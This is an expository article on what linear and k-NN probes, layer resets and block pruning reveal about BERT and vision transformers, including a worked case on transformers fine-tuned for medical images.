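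The class token's vector has three numbers and starts at (0, 0, 0). Layer 1 collects e and s from the patches. Layer 2 computes |e + s| − 1, which equals e × s, and adds it to the third number. Layer 3 multiplies the third number by 1.2. The head outputs "species A" if that number is positive. A reset layer adds numbers between −0.3 and 0.3 that are unrelated to the leaf.

| Layer | Its output | Linear probe | Network's accuracy after resetting the layer |
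|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (e, s, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | (e, s, e × s) | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | (e, s, 1.2 × e × s) | 100% | 100% |

Layer 3 has a perfect probe score, but resetting it does no harm, because the answer was already in the stream and the reset layer's small random additions can't change its sign. After layer 1, the probe still scores no better than guessing, yet layer 2 has nothing to combine without layer 1. A linear probe fitted in the usual way gives e and s no weight, and even the best possible straight line would classify only 75% of the leaves correctly.

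Unless the vector also held many irrelevant features, a k-NN probe would do better at layer 1, because leaves with the same edge and stalk are the same species.

Real networks have many layers like layer 3. To avoid crediting such layers with forming a concept, the method in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) picks the layer where the probe's score for examples of that concept rises most steeply. This method would correctly exclude layer 3 of the toy network, but it would also miss layer 1.

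### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

In the toy network, the head does use the readable answer, but a probe can also find information that is irrelevant to a network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task because it never varied. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On one recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, the probe was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% when the same design had trained on an equal amount of data in mixed tenses.

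Much of this information came from the networks' word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the tense score of another recurrent network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. So a probe on a pretrained network may detect information left over from pretraining, whether or not the network now uses it.

One can test whether a network uses some information by deleting it and seeing what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe to read a property from the model's output vectors, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did meaningfully better than always giving the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. As a control, they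 removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Linear probe | Always the most common answer | Word prediction before deletion | After deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

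The probe identified phrase boundaries accurately, but deleting them did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only about 0.09 with the damage from deletion, although six points are too few to estimate the true relationship reliably.

Phrase boundaries may still matter earlier in the network. When Elazar and colleagues deleted information about them from the middle layers, BERT became somewhat worse at predicting hidden words. The layers where a property mattered also differed from the layers where a probe could read it. For hidden words, deleting the part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, while a probe could read it accurately only towards the last layers. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, the probe scored above 80% at every layer, but the damage peaked at layer 11.

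A model may still use information even if deleting it doesn't hurt performance, so a harmless deletion is weaker evidence than a harmful one. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that deleting properties that should have mattered for a reasoning task left performance mostly unchanged. Its explanation is that the network probably stored the information in several ways and the method removed too little of it.

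*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the features a probe relies on by whether they also strongly influence the language model's output. Removing the influential features changed the model's answers far more often than removing an equal number of random features. Removing the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. A probe can therefore score well while relying partly on features the model doesn't use.

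### Probe scores and fine-tuning in BERT

Deletion tests a finished network. Tamkin and colleagues designed partial re-initialisation to test whether the layers with the best probe scores are also the ones whose pretrained weights are worth keeping for fine-tuning. They used BERT-Base and three tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

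In the main experiment, they kept the word embeddings and the first k layers, gave every later layer random weights, and fine-tuned the whole network. They did this for every k from 0 to 12. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the average of each layer's token vectors in the frozen pretrained network.

The probes scored near chance at the first six layers of BERT, its lower half, in all three tasks. But keeping the early layers and resetting all the others gave much better results after fine-tuning than resetting everything. Like layer 1 of the toy network, the early layers evidently supplied something that training could build on, even though it didn't yet separate the classes.

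The amount of fine-tuning data changed which layers mattered. With 5,000 or 50,000 examples, most of the benefit of pretraining came from the early layers. With 500 examples, more of the benefit came from the middle and later layers, except on SST-2, and the curve of fine-tuned performance looked much more like the curve of probe scores.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lies between two extremes. At one extreme is probing, which can't change the layers below the probe and so can use only what they already compute. At the other is fine-tuning with unlimited data, which could replace the pretrained weights completely. A small dataset allows few useful updates before the network starts to memorise the examples, so the network has to rely on its existing processing, which is roughly what a probe measures. With more data, it can learn substitutes for the middle and later layers.

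This account is plausible, but the researchers left it for others to test. A direct test would vary the number of updates while keeping the data the same, since more data also gives the network more variety to learn from. The researchers also ran each setting 50 times with 500 examples, but only three times with 5,000 or 50,000.

The low probe scores may also understate how much can be read from the early layers. Words such as "dull" and "wonderful" are strong clues to a review's sentiment, so a linear probe on an average of early token vectors should do clearly better than chance on SST-2. The paper lists a learning rate of 0.00002 for all its tasks, which is normal for fine-tuning but very low for a linear probe. If the probes used it too, they may have missed information that was there. But that wouldn't explain why the benefit of keeping a layer depended so much on the amount of data.

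### Which layers BERT can relearn

Resetting everything above layer k changes both the position and the number of pretrained layers. Tamkin and colleagues therefore also tested blocks of three neighbouring layers, using 5,000 examples and ten runs for each block. They reset only the block to see whether the network needed it, and separately reset the other nine layers to see how much the block could achieve alone.

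Early blocks were generally the most useful in both versions, but the pattern varied by task. For QNLI, almost all the benefit came from the first four layers. Resetting the middle layers particularly hurt performance on SST-2, and for CoLA the benefit was spread more evenly. A layer's usefulness therefore depends on the task as well as on the pretrained network.

Resetting a single layer before fine-tuning made little difference, except for the first layer on CoLA. The researchers suggest that neighbouring layers hold the same information, or that the trained layers on either side help the randomised layer learn a useful role during fine-tuning. Since either effect could hide what layer 7 of the leaf classifier contributes, the botanist would learn more from resetting layers 6 to 8 together before fine-tuning than from resetting layer 7 alone.

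Tamkin and colleagues tested whether pretrained weights help simply because their magnitudes suit training, in which case the order of the layers wouldn't matter. They randomly shuffled all 12 pretrained layers before fine-tuning. On average, the shuffled networks did little better than a network with random weights. Orders that worked relatively well for one task also tended to work for the others, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.83 over ten orders.

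Sun and colleagues did only moderate damage when they reordered the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, but they left the first and last layers in place. The shuffled BERT usually had a different layer at the bottom. If the first layer matters as much as most resets suggest, moving it could account for much of the apparent conflict between the two results.

In other networks, part of the benefit does come from the size of the weights. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pretrained small transformers, most with two layers, on simple artificial tasks such as repeating a sequence. They then shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their scale but not their pattern, as does a random draw with matched mean and variance. After fine-tuning, the shuffled networks kept some of the benefit of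 pretraining for sorting numbers, but lost most of it for finding an item in a long sequence. Experiments that use partial re-initialisation should include this control.

### Why it can help to throw the top layers away

Pretrained weights can even be worse than random ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned BERT-Large, which has 24 layers, on small datasets. Before fine-tuning, they put new random weights in between one and six of the top layers and in the small layer that prepares the class token for the classifier. They chose the number of layers on validation data and ran each setting with 20 random seeds. These are some of the average test scores, which are accuracies except for CoLA, where the score is a correlation multiplied by 100:

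| Task | Training examples | All layers pretrained, 3 epochs | Top layers reset, 3 epochs | All layers pretrained, longer training | Top layers reset, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 2,500 | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| MNLI (the same, with three answers) | 1,000 | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 1,000 | 74.0 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
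| CoLA | 8,600 | 63.0 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 61.9 |

Resetting the top layers helped on every task after three epochs, by 14 points on MNLI. With longer training, the advantage mostly shrank to about a point or less. The pretrained top layers therefore seem to slow learning more than they limit what the network can eventually learn. The researchers suggest that these layers are too specialised in BERT's pretraining task, filling in missing words. These layers' weights also changed less during fine-tuning when they started from random values, as one would expect if the pretrained values were a poor starting point.

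These results show only that the pretrained weights in BERT's top layers were a bad starting point for fine-tuning. Those layers learn new weights during fine-tuning, so BERT may still need them.

Tamkin and colleagues found later layers more useful when data was scarce, while Zhang, Wu and colleagues improved performance on small datasets by resetting some of the later layers. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues reset at most the top quarter of a deeper network, and found that performance levelled off or fell when they reset too many layers. Both results would make sense if the upper-middle layers of BERT are useful on small datasets and the last few are not.

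In RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained for longer on more data, the method raised the average RTE score from 78.2 to 83.5, largely by preventing some very bad runs. It slightly lowered the score in two other models, ELECTRA and BART.

Probing and resetting agree in a case from speech recognition. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) describes tests on wav2vec 2.0, which learns from recordings without transcripts. In the pretrained model, the last few layers represented words and speech sounds less well than the middle ones. The researchers predicted that these layers would be a poor starting point for transcription, and reset one to three of them before fine-tuning. Resetting lowered the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1% with ten minutes of transcribed speech, but only from 11.3% to 10.9% with ten hours. As in BERT, the benefit was largest when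 there was little data.

Resetting layers can help image networks too. *ReFine* (2022) reports that giving the topmost layers new random weights before fine-tuning on a few examples improved results when the new pictures came from a very different source, such as medical images. Resetting more of the network than that made the results worse.

Resetting whole layers may also discard useful weights. Shinnick and colleagues transferred weights from a network pretrained on repeating sequences, then tested the result on finding an item in a long sequence. It got 18.8% right when they transferred every weight, and 99.0% when they kept only the attention weights and reset the rest. The feed-forward weights had cancelled out the benefit of the attention weights, so a test of the whole network would have suggested that pretraining was little use. For adding numbers written in reverse, keeping the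 feed-forward weights worked better than keeping the attention weights.

### Refit the probe after a deletion

A common shortcut is to delete only the one direction that a probe uses, then measure how much worse the network performs. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this can't establish whether the network needs the information. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion replaces a layer's output h with

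h′ = h − (h · w)w.

Suppose a layer stores the answer y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. If the later layers use the first copy, the network also fails, even though the layer still contains the answer. If they use the second copy, the network works as before, even though it still depends on the answer.

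Jiang tested small four-layer networks, including transformers, on three tasks that require keeping track of something, such as whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. In 58 of 60 trained networks, a linear probe refitted after the deletion came within two percentage points of the original accuracy, so a new probe could still find almost all of the information.

He then used Elazar and colleagues' method of repeated deletion and measured the share of above-chance accuracy that each network lost. In the transformer that tracked odd and even, removing an average of 96 of the 128 directions reduced that accuracy by 94.5%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by 0.1%. For this task and one other, deleting a single direction had reduced it by at most 4.9%, which would have made the information look unimportant. However, an appendix gives a much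 larger figure, about 32%, for a single direction in the odd-and-even transformer, so the difference between single and repeated deletion may be smaller than it looks.

Random deletions are an essential control when a method removes so much. On a task that involved counting open brackets, deleting 100 random directions from the transformer removed 59% of its above-chance accuracy. The comparison was clearer with 32 directions, where deleting the probe's directions removed 83% of that accuracy and deleting random ones removed 4%.

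The botanist can run a similar check with k-NN. After deleting directions from layer 11's output, the botanist deletes the same directions from the stored training vectors and searches for neighbours again. If the score is still close to 90%, the species is still readable, so the network's accuracy after the deletion can't show whether the network needs that information.

Resets need the same check. After resetting layer 11, the botanist can run a new probe on x₁₁. If the probe can still read the species, the small drop shows only that the network can do without layer 11's trained weights. Deleting the species information from the layer's output would probably still ruin the classifier.

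### Where probes and interventions peak

Jiang also compared depth profiles in three pretrained language models that he had fine-tuned to count open brackets. Two were transformers, and the third was Mamba, a network that carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention. Layers are numbered from 0, and the drops come from deleting the probe's single direction:

| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Layer with the largest drop | Size of that drop |
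|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 7 | 30 points |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 9 | 21 points |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 19 | 46 points |

In each model, the probe did best several layers above the point where deleting its direction did the most damage. The exact positions are uncertain, since each result averages four fine-tuning runs and the standard deviations of the drops were between 19 and 23 points. Jiang also acknowledges that deleting one direction doesn't test whether the model needs the information. The profile shows only where the model is most easily disrupted along the probe's direction. He didn't use repeated deletion to compare layers. Even at a single layer, deleting up to 256 directions left a new probe above chance in 12 of 16 tests on pretrained models.

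*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar gap with a different intervention. The researchers added a vector to one layer's output to make a model express an emotion, and compared the effect at each layer with a probe's accuracy there. In three models that handle text, sound and images, the layer with the strongest effect was 7, 10 and 9 layers away from the layer with the highest probe accuracy. The researchers had decided beforehand to count either a gap of at least 5 layers or a correlation below 0.30 as a disagreement. All three models met the first condition but not the second, with correlations of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.36. Probe accuracy roughly indicated which layers would respond, but was a poor way to pick the best one.

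Sometimes a probe can't rank the layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B was 100% accurate at every layer, even though the layers contributed differently to the output.

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) seem to find the opposite, a correlation between how much a probe relies on a layer and how much damage removing that layer does. They trained a linear probe to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. The probe read a weighted average of all the model's layers, with the weights learned in training. They then removed three neighbouring layers at a time from the average, or shuffled a layer's vectors between examples. Removing layers with larger weights tended to harm the probe more, and the middle layers mattered most.

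However, the first experiment harmed the probe's predictions and didn't alter the language model's answers, which the model had already produced. Jiang changed the vectors inside a running model and scored the model's own performance, so the two results don't conflict. Some correlation is also expected in the first experiment, because removing a layer with a large weight changes the average more.

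That can't be the whole explanation, since a probe that gave every layer the same weight did about as well and lost the most accuracy when the same middle layers were missing. So the middle layers do seem to hold the clearest signs of whether an answer is correct. Someone building a confidence score for a language model can use this result to choose which layers to read, but the result doesn't show which layers an engineer could remove.

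## A worked case: both measurements on image transformers fine-tuned for medicine

The leaf classifier's scores are invented, but Matsoukas and colleagues ran resets and k-NN probes on the same real networks, which they had fine-tuned to classify medical images. They concluded that the later layers of their vision transformers added little, and tested this by cutting a 12-block network down to its first 5 blocks. After fine-tuning, the short network did about as well as the full one. The tasks therefore don't require the later blocks, though the full network may still use them.

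### What pretrained weights were worth

Labelled medical images are scarce, so engineers often start from a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Researchers disagree about why this helps. *Transfusion* (2019) reported that pretraining hardly improved performance on two large medical tasks. Neyshabur and colleagues cut the images for the new task into squares and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but keeps the pixel values, and found that pretrained weights still sped up training. So reusing learned visual features can't explain all of the benefit.

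Matsoukas and colleagues compared four networks with 22 to 29 million weights each. DeiT-S is a Vision Transformer with 12 blocks. Swin-T is a transformer that applies attention within small windows at several scales, which makes it more like a convolutional network. InceptionV3 and ResNet50 are convolutional networks, which have assumptions about images built into their design, for example that nearby pixels are related. DeiT-S has to learn most of this from data.

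Each network started from pretrained weights, ordinary random weights, or random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones. The matched random weights test whether pretraining helps merely by giving the weights a suitable scale. The researchers fine-tuned each version five times on each of five datasets. These are the average scores for two of the networks:

| Dataset | Images | DeiT-S: random | DeiT-S: matched random | DeiT-S: pretrained | ResNet50: random | ResNet50: matched random | ResNet50: pretrained |
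|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS (eye disease) | 3,662 | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| DDSM (mammograms) | 10,239 | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 25,331 | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 224,316 | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| PatchCamelyon (lymph nodes) | 327,680 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

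Every score has a maximum of 1, but the measures differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable. APTOS uses a kappa score, which measures agreement between predicted and true severity grades. It is 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. ISIC uses recall, the share of cases of a condition that the network finds. The other three use the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

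On APTOS, pretraining raised DeiT-S's score by 0.210, and matching the mean and variance of the pretrained weights accounted for only 0.037 of that. The pattern of the weights therefore mattered much more than their scale. ResNet50 gained only 0.043 from pretraining, mainly because it did much better than DeiT-S when both started from random weights. With pretrained weights, the two networks were about equal.

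Matsoukas and colleagues agree with *Transfusion* that pretraining helps convolutional networks little on the two largest datasets, and they attribute most of this small gain to the scale of the pretrained weights. Their scores support that explanation in only one of four cases. For ResNet50 on PatchCamelyon, random weights matched to that scale gave 0.011 of the 0.012 gain. For ResNet50 on CheXpert, and for InceptionV3 on both datasets, the matched weights did no better than ordinary random weights.

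The researchers also conclude that pretraining helps more when the dataset is small and when its images resemble ImageNet. They can't separate these two effects with their five datasets, because the two largest are also the least like ImageNet by their own measure. Fine-tuning on a few thousand of the CheXpert images would help separate them, since it would change the amount of data without changing the type of image.

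### Which blocks need the pretrained weights

To find out where in the network pretraining matters, Matsoukas and colleagues used a mixed initialisation. They divided DeiT-S into 14 modules: the patch embedding, the 12 blocks and the final normalisation. The first n modules got pretrained weights and the rest got matched random weights, so with n = 5 only the patch embedding and blocks 1 to 4 were pretrained. The researchers then fine-tuned the whole network, and repeated this for different values of n.

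Transferring the first few blocks improved DeiT-S sharply, but transferring the later ones added little or nothing. In the convolutional networks, each additional transferred module brought a modest gain on small datasets and almost none on large ones. Swin-T behaved like DeiT-S on small datasets and more like a convolutional network on large ones. These patterns changed little with the size of DeiT or ResNet.

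This is the same kind of experiment as partial re-initialisation in BERT, with a control for the scale of the weights. It also has the same weakness. Matsoukas and colleagues always transferred modules from the input upwards, so a larger n means more pretrained blocks as well as later ones. Pretrained late blocks may add little simply because the network already has enough pretrained blocks. One could test this by transferring only blocks 5 to 8, or only blocks 9 to 12.

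The early blocks may be hard to replace because of what their attention does. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to. In the lowest layers of large Vision Transformers pretrained on 300 million images, some attention heads attended to nearby patches and others to the whole image. In the same models trained only on ImageNet, the lower layers didn't learn to attend locally, and the models performed much worse.

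Matsoukas and colleagues found a similar contrast in DeiT-S. With pretrained weights, the early blocks attended both locally and globally. When those blocks started from matched random weights, their attention remained mostly global after fine-tuning on medical images. DeiT-S had learned local attention from ImageNet alone, unlike the networks that Raghu and colleagues tested, perhaps because it is much smaller or was trained differently. The explanation is plausible because local attention coincided with good scores, but neither study varied attention distance alone to test whether it affects performance.

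### What the resets restored

After fine-tuning, Matsoukas and colleagues reset one layer at a time to the weights it had when fine-tuning began. Few layers were critical in fully pretrained networks. Almost all of DeiT-S's layers were robust to the reset, while ResNet50 was sensitive in its final layers and where the scale of the representation changes.

The researchers reasonably interpret this robustness as evidence that the network reuses its pretrained features. The resets restored pretrained weights, so the robustness isn't evidence that the robust layers are idle.

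The mixed networks give stronger evidence about the later blocks. Suppose the patch embedding and blocks 1 to 4 start pretrained and blocks 5 to 12 start random. Resetting block 3 restores its ImageNet weights, but resetting block 9 restores random weights. If the network still works after block 9 is reset, it doesn't need trained weights in that block, as long as the neighbouring blocks keep theirs.

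In these mixed transformers, the critical layers often appeared where the pretrained weights ended and the random ones began. The layers after that were robust. It seems the first random layers learned to adapt the pretrained features to the medical task, and the layers above them needed little training. However, the researchers reset only one layer at a time, and some other networks have failed when several robust layers were reset together. Resetting all the layers above the boundary at once would test whether the network needed any of their training.

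It is also unclear which weights the researchers reset. The main text says only that they reset one layer at a time. One passage in the published *Appendix for What makes transfer learning work for medical images* says that the resets in DeiT-S covered the patch embedding and the self-attention sub-layers, but a table there lists the attention and feed-forward sub-layers as the parts used for the resets.

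If the passage is correct, the experiment left out the feed-forward weights, which make up two-thirds of the weights in each block. These mattered at least as much as attention weights in most of the transformers covered earlier, so the experiment could have missed critical parts. Neither account describes resetting a whole block. The researchers have published their code, which should show what they did. Until someone checks it, the safest conclusion is that the attention sub-layers of fine-tuned DeiT-S were mostly robust.

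Glandorf and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Pruning by Block Benefit*, give a reason to test both types of sub-layer. They trained small classifiers on the vectors entering and leaving each sub-layer of a Vision Transformer and measured how much the classification loss fell between the two. Attention produced almost all of the improvement in the class token, while the feed-forward sub-layers mainly improved the patch vectors. Resetting only attention would test the direct route into the class token but miss much of the processing that prepares the patches.

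### Where the nearest-neighbour curves level off

For the k-NN probe, Matsoukas and colleagues found the 200 training images nearest to each test image by cosine similarity. They applied the probe to DeiT-S after every attention and feed-forward sub-layer, and to the convolutional networks after selected layers or blocks.

The transformers' curves rose steeply and then levelled off. The convolutional networks improved more steadily, with larger jumps at some of the layers that had proved critical in the resets. The researchers conclude that the later layers of the transformers "do not seem to contribute further to solve the task".

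That conclusion is most convincing for the mixed networks, where the plateau tended to start at the first randomly initialised layer, which is also where critical layers often appeared. The two measurements therefore agree, with the k-NN score rising where the network depends on its training and flattening where single resets do little harm. Both measurements are necessary because the resets show that the later layers needed little training, while the probe shows that the classes were already easy to tell apart.

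But the plateau moves when the researchers change how many blocks they transfer, so it can't be a fixed property of DeiT-S. It doesn't show, for example, that a Vision Transformer needs only five blocks to recognise eye disease. In a mixed network, the last blocks may seem to contribute little because they started from random weights and were trained on too little medical data to learn much.

The fully pretrained DeiT-S is harder to interpret. Matsoukas and colleagues compared each layer's representations before and after fine-tuning. Those in the early and middle layers stayed most similar, while those in the later layers moved away from their ImageNet versions, even though single resets did little harm. Small changes in earlier layers could have altered the later layers' output without any important change to the later layers' own weights. Or several later layers may have adapted together,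 so that any one of them could return to its old weights without much damage.

The contrast with convolutional networks is partly due to how the researchers took feature vectors from each model. For DeiT-S, they used the class token, so a steep early rise in its score may show information arriving from the patches rather than better features being computed. For convolutional networks, they averaged the features from all positions, which already differ between images at the first layer.

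Matsoukas and colleagues also tried the patch vectors, alone and joined to the class token, and found similar trends. But that comparison shows only the highest k-NN score at any depth for each mixed initialisation, so it doesn't show whether the patches' curves rise and level off at the same layers. A fairer comparison would plot the average patch vector's score at every layer next to the ResNet50 curve.

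The length of training could affect the plateau too. Glandorf and Rosenhahn found that when a network was adapting to a new type of image, its deeper blocks became useful for classification only late in training. If fine-tuning stops too soon, these blocks may appear to contribute nothing. Matsoukas and colleagues reduced this risk by lowering the learning rate whenever validation performance stopped improving.

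### Whether 200 neighbours are too many

The researchers trained on 70% of APTOS, about 2,560 images, so 200 neighbours are 7.8% of the stored images. For CheXpert, they trained on 80% of a much larger dataset, and 200 neighbours are only 0.11%. The same k therefore covers a share of the data 70 times larger on APTOS.

Suppose one of the five grades of eye disease makes up 5% of the images, or 128 stored examples. Even if a layer grouped that grade perfectly, at least 72 of the 200 nearest neighbours would have a different grade, though the correct grade could still win if each neighbour's vote counted equally. But if an early layer placed only half of the 128 examples among the nearest 200, the correct grade would get 64 votes and the other grades 136. The correct grade would then lose if most of those 136 votes went to one common grade. With only 20 neighbours (k = 20), the same layer might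 classify the image correctly.

The kappa score may partly hide this problem. It penalises an error by the square of its size, so confusing neighbouring grades carries a sixteenth of the penalty for confusing the lowest with the highest. If the large k mostly made the probe grade severe cases as slightly less severe, the curve would fall only a little, even though the probe might miss every case in a grade.

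The value of k could change the layer where the plateau seems to begin on APTOS. It probably doesn't explain the plateau itself, because the transformers' curves also levelled off on the large datasets. Repeating the analysis with 5, 20 and 50 neighbours would show how much the starting layer depends on k, and would need no new training. Reporting how many images of each grade the probe classified correctly would also help.

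### The five-block network

If the later blocks contribute so little, a network should do well without them. Matsoukas and colleagues kept the first 5 pretrained blocks of DeiT-S, discarded the other 7 and fine-tuned what was left. They obtained these averages, with the standard deviation over runs in brackets:

| Dataset | 12 blocks | 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 0.894 (0.017) | 0.894 (0.005) |
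| DDSM | 0.949 (0.011) | 0.951 (0.001) |
| ISIC | 0.824 (0.008) | 0.812 (0.016) |
| CheXpert | 0.792 (0.001) | 0.792 (0.001) |
| PatchCamelyon | 0.962 (0.003) | 0.962 (0.004) |

On CheXpert and PatchCamelyon, the scores vary so little between runs that any real loss is probably very small. The evidence is weaker for ISIC. If each average comes from five runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.008, so the observed drop of 0.012 could be due to chance. A true loss of 0.02 would also be quite compatible with these results.

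This is the paper's most useful result for an engineer. The short network needs about half the memory and computation, and these tasks evidently don't require all 12 blocks. The result also agrees with the mixed initialisation experiment, where transferring the later blocks brought little benefit.

This result is weaker evidence about what the 12-block network does. Fine-tuning changed the 5 remaining blocks, and the new classifier learned to use their output directly. The 5 blocks may have learned to perform computations that blocks 6 to 12 perform in the full network.

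A better test of the full network would be to fine-tune all 12 blocks, remove blocks 6 to 12, freeze the first five, and train a new classifier on their output. If this classifier scored 0.894 on APTOS, the later blocks would have added almost nothing it needed. If it scored 0.80 while the short network scored 0.894 after full fine-tuning, the full network must have been relying on its later blocks even though the task didn't require them.

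### Removing blocks from newer and larger networks

Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, came closer to this test by removing blocks without retraining the rest. They passed 512 photographs through each network, measured the cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving each block, and removed the blocks that changed the vectors least. In one experiment, they tested the pruned networks on ImageNet with their original classifiers.

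DeiT-Base, a larger relative of DeiT-S with the same number of blocks, scored 81.8% when intact. Its accuracy fell to 67.8% without 5 blocks and 38.5% without 6. Removing 7 would presumably have lowered it further, whereas DeiT-S lost almost no accuracy on medical images after 7 blocks were removed and it was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning may account for much of this difference, but the tasks also differ, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and APTOS has 5.

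Viespoli and Nanni found that blocks 2, 3, 9 and 11 were the easiest to remove from DeiT-Base. Blocks 2 and 3 are near the input, where Matsoukas and colleagues found pretrained weights most valuable. These findings could both hold if neighbouring early blocks can compensate for one another. A network might perform adequately without blocks 2 and 3 but still do badly if all its early blocks start from random weights.

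Training can matter as much as architecture. ViT-Base and DeiT-Base have the same design but were trained differently. With 4 blocks removed from each, ViT-Base's ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 3.3%, while DeiT-Base still scored 72.2%. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that the similarity between layers varies with both architecture and training, and that similarity alone doesn't establish that a layer is redundant.

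Viespoli and Nanni also tested four networks on 12 other datasets, including images of the larynx and breast tumours. They kept the remaining blocks frozen and trained a new linear classifier for each task. The table gives the average accuracies:

| Network | Total blocks | None removed | 4 removed | 8 removed | 12 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | 79.3% | 77.3% | 65.6% | 14.3% |
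| SwinV2-Base | 24 | 80.0% | 81.4% | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| DINOv3 ViT-Large | 24 | 84.9% | 77.2% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 40 | 82.0% | 82.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learned from images without labels. DINOv2-Giant could lose 8 of its 40 blocks with little effect on average accuracy. That average includes a small breast-tumour dataset on which the intact network's classifier failed to train properly, which makes the intact network look worse than it should. But the typical change in accuracy was also well within 2 percentage points in a separate statistical test that gave less weight to extreme results.

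DINOv3 was much more fragile. Losing 8 of its 24 blocks lowered its average accuracy by almost 28 points, while SwinV2-Base, which also has 24 blocks, improved slightly. So having more blocks doesn't guarantee that a network can do without some of them. Viespoli and Nanni suspect that DINOv3 has little spare capacity because its developers trained it to imitate a much larger network, with about 7 billion weights. They present this as a hypothesis because they tested only one network trained this way.

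A shorter network can do better on some medical images. Viespoli and Nanni removed 4 of ViT-Base's 12 blocks and trained a new classifier, and accuracy on a larynx dataset rose from 91.3% to 95.5%. They chose this version by its validation accuracy and then tested it on separate images, so the gain isn't simply the best of many test scores. The result comes from only one dataset, but it supports the idea that some late processing for everyday photographs can be unhelpful for medical images.

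### Whether newer networks reuse their features and level off early

Newer networks don't always plateau early. *DINOv3* (2025) reports linear-probe results for every layer of its 7-billion-weight Vision Transformer. Accuracy at classifying everyday photographs rose smoothly through the network, and the last layer was a good default choice. This isn't a direct replication of the work by Matsoukas and colleagues, because the probe and the type of image were different and the network was frozen.

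The most useful layers may be different for medical images. *Revealing Task-Dependent Layer Relevance via Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion* (2026) describes a probe that combines all the layers of a frozen Vision Transformer and learns how much weight to give each one. Across 9 pretrained networks and 19 datasets, tasks similar to pretraining relied on the final layer, while medical and satellite images benefited from intermediate layers. Similarly, in the k-NN results of Matsoukas and colleagues, the best score sometimes fell slightly when they transferred more of the late blocks. They suggest that these blocks had become biased towards the pretraining task.

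*Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* more strongly challenges the idea that fine-tuned networks mostly keep their pretrained features. Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three Vision Transformers of the same size on medical images. The networks did better than one trained from random weights, but their representations became very different from the pretrained ones. After fine-tuning on images of skin lesions, all three networks' similarity to their pretrained versions was generally below 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

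Zu and colleagues then ran k-NN probes on ImageNet to see how much of the original task the networks could still do. After fine-tuning on skin lesions, a network pretrained with ImageNet labels scored 71.7%, while DINOv2 scored 5.9%. The comparison favours the first network because it was pretrained on ImageNet classification, but DINOv2 had still lost most of its ability to group everyday photographs by class.

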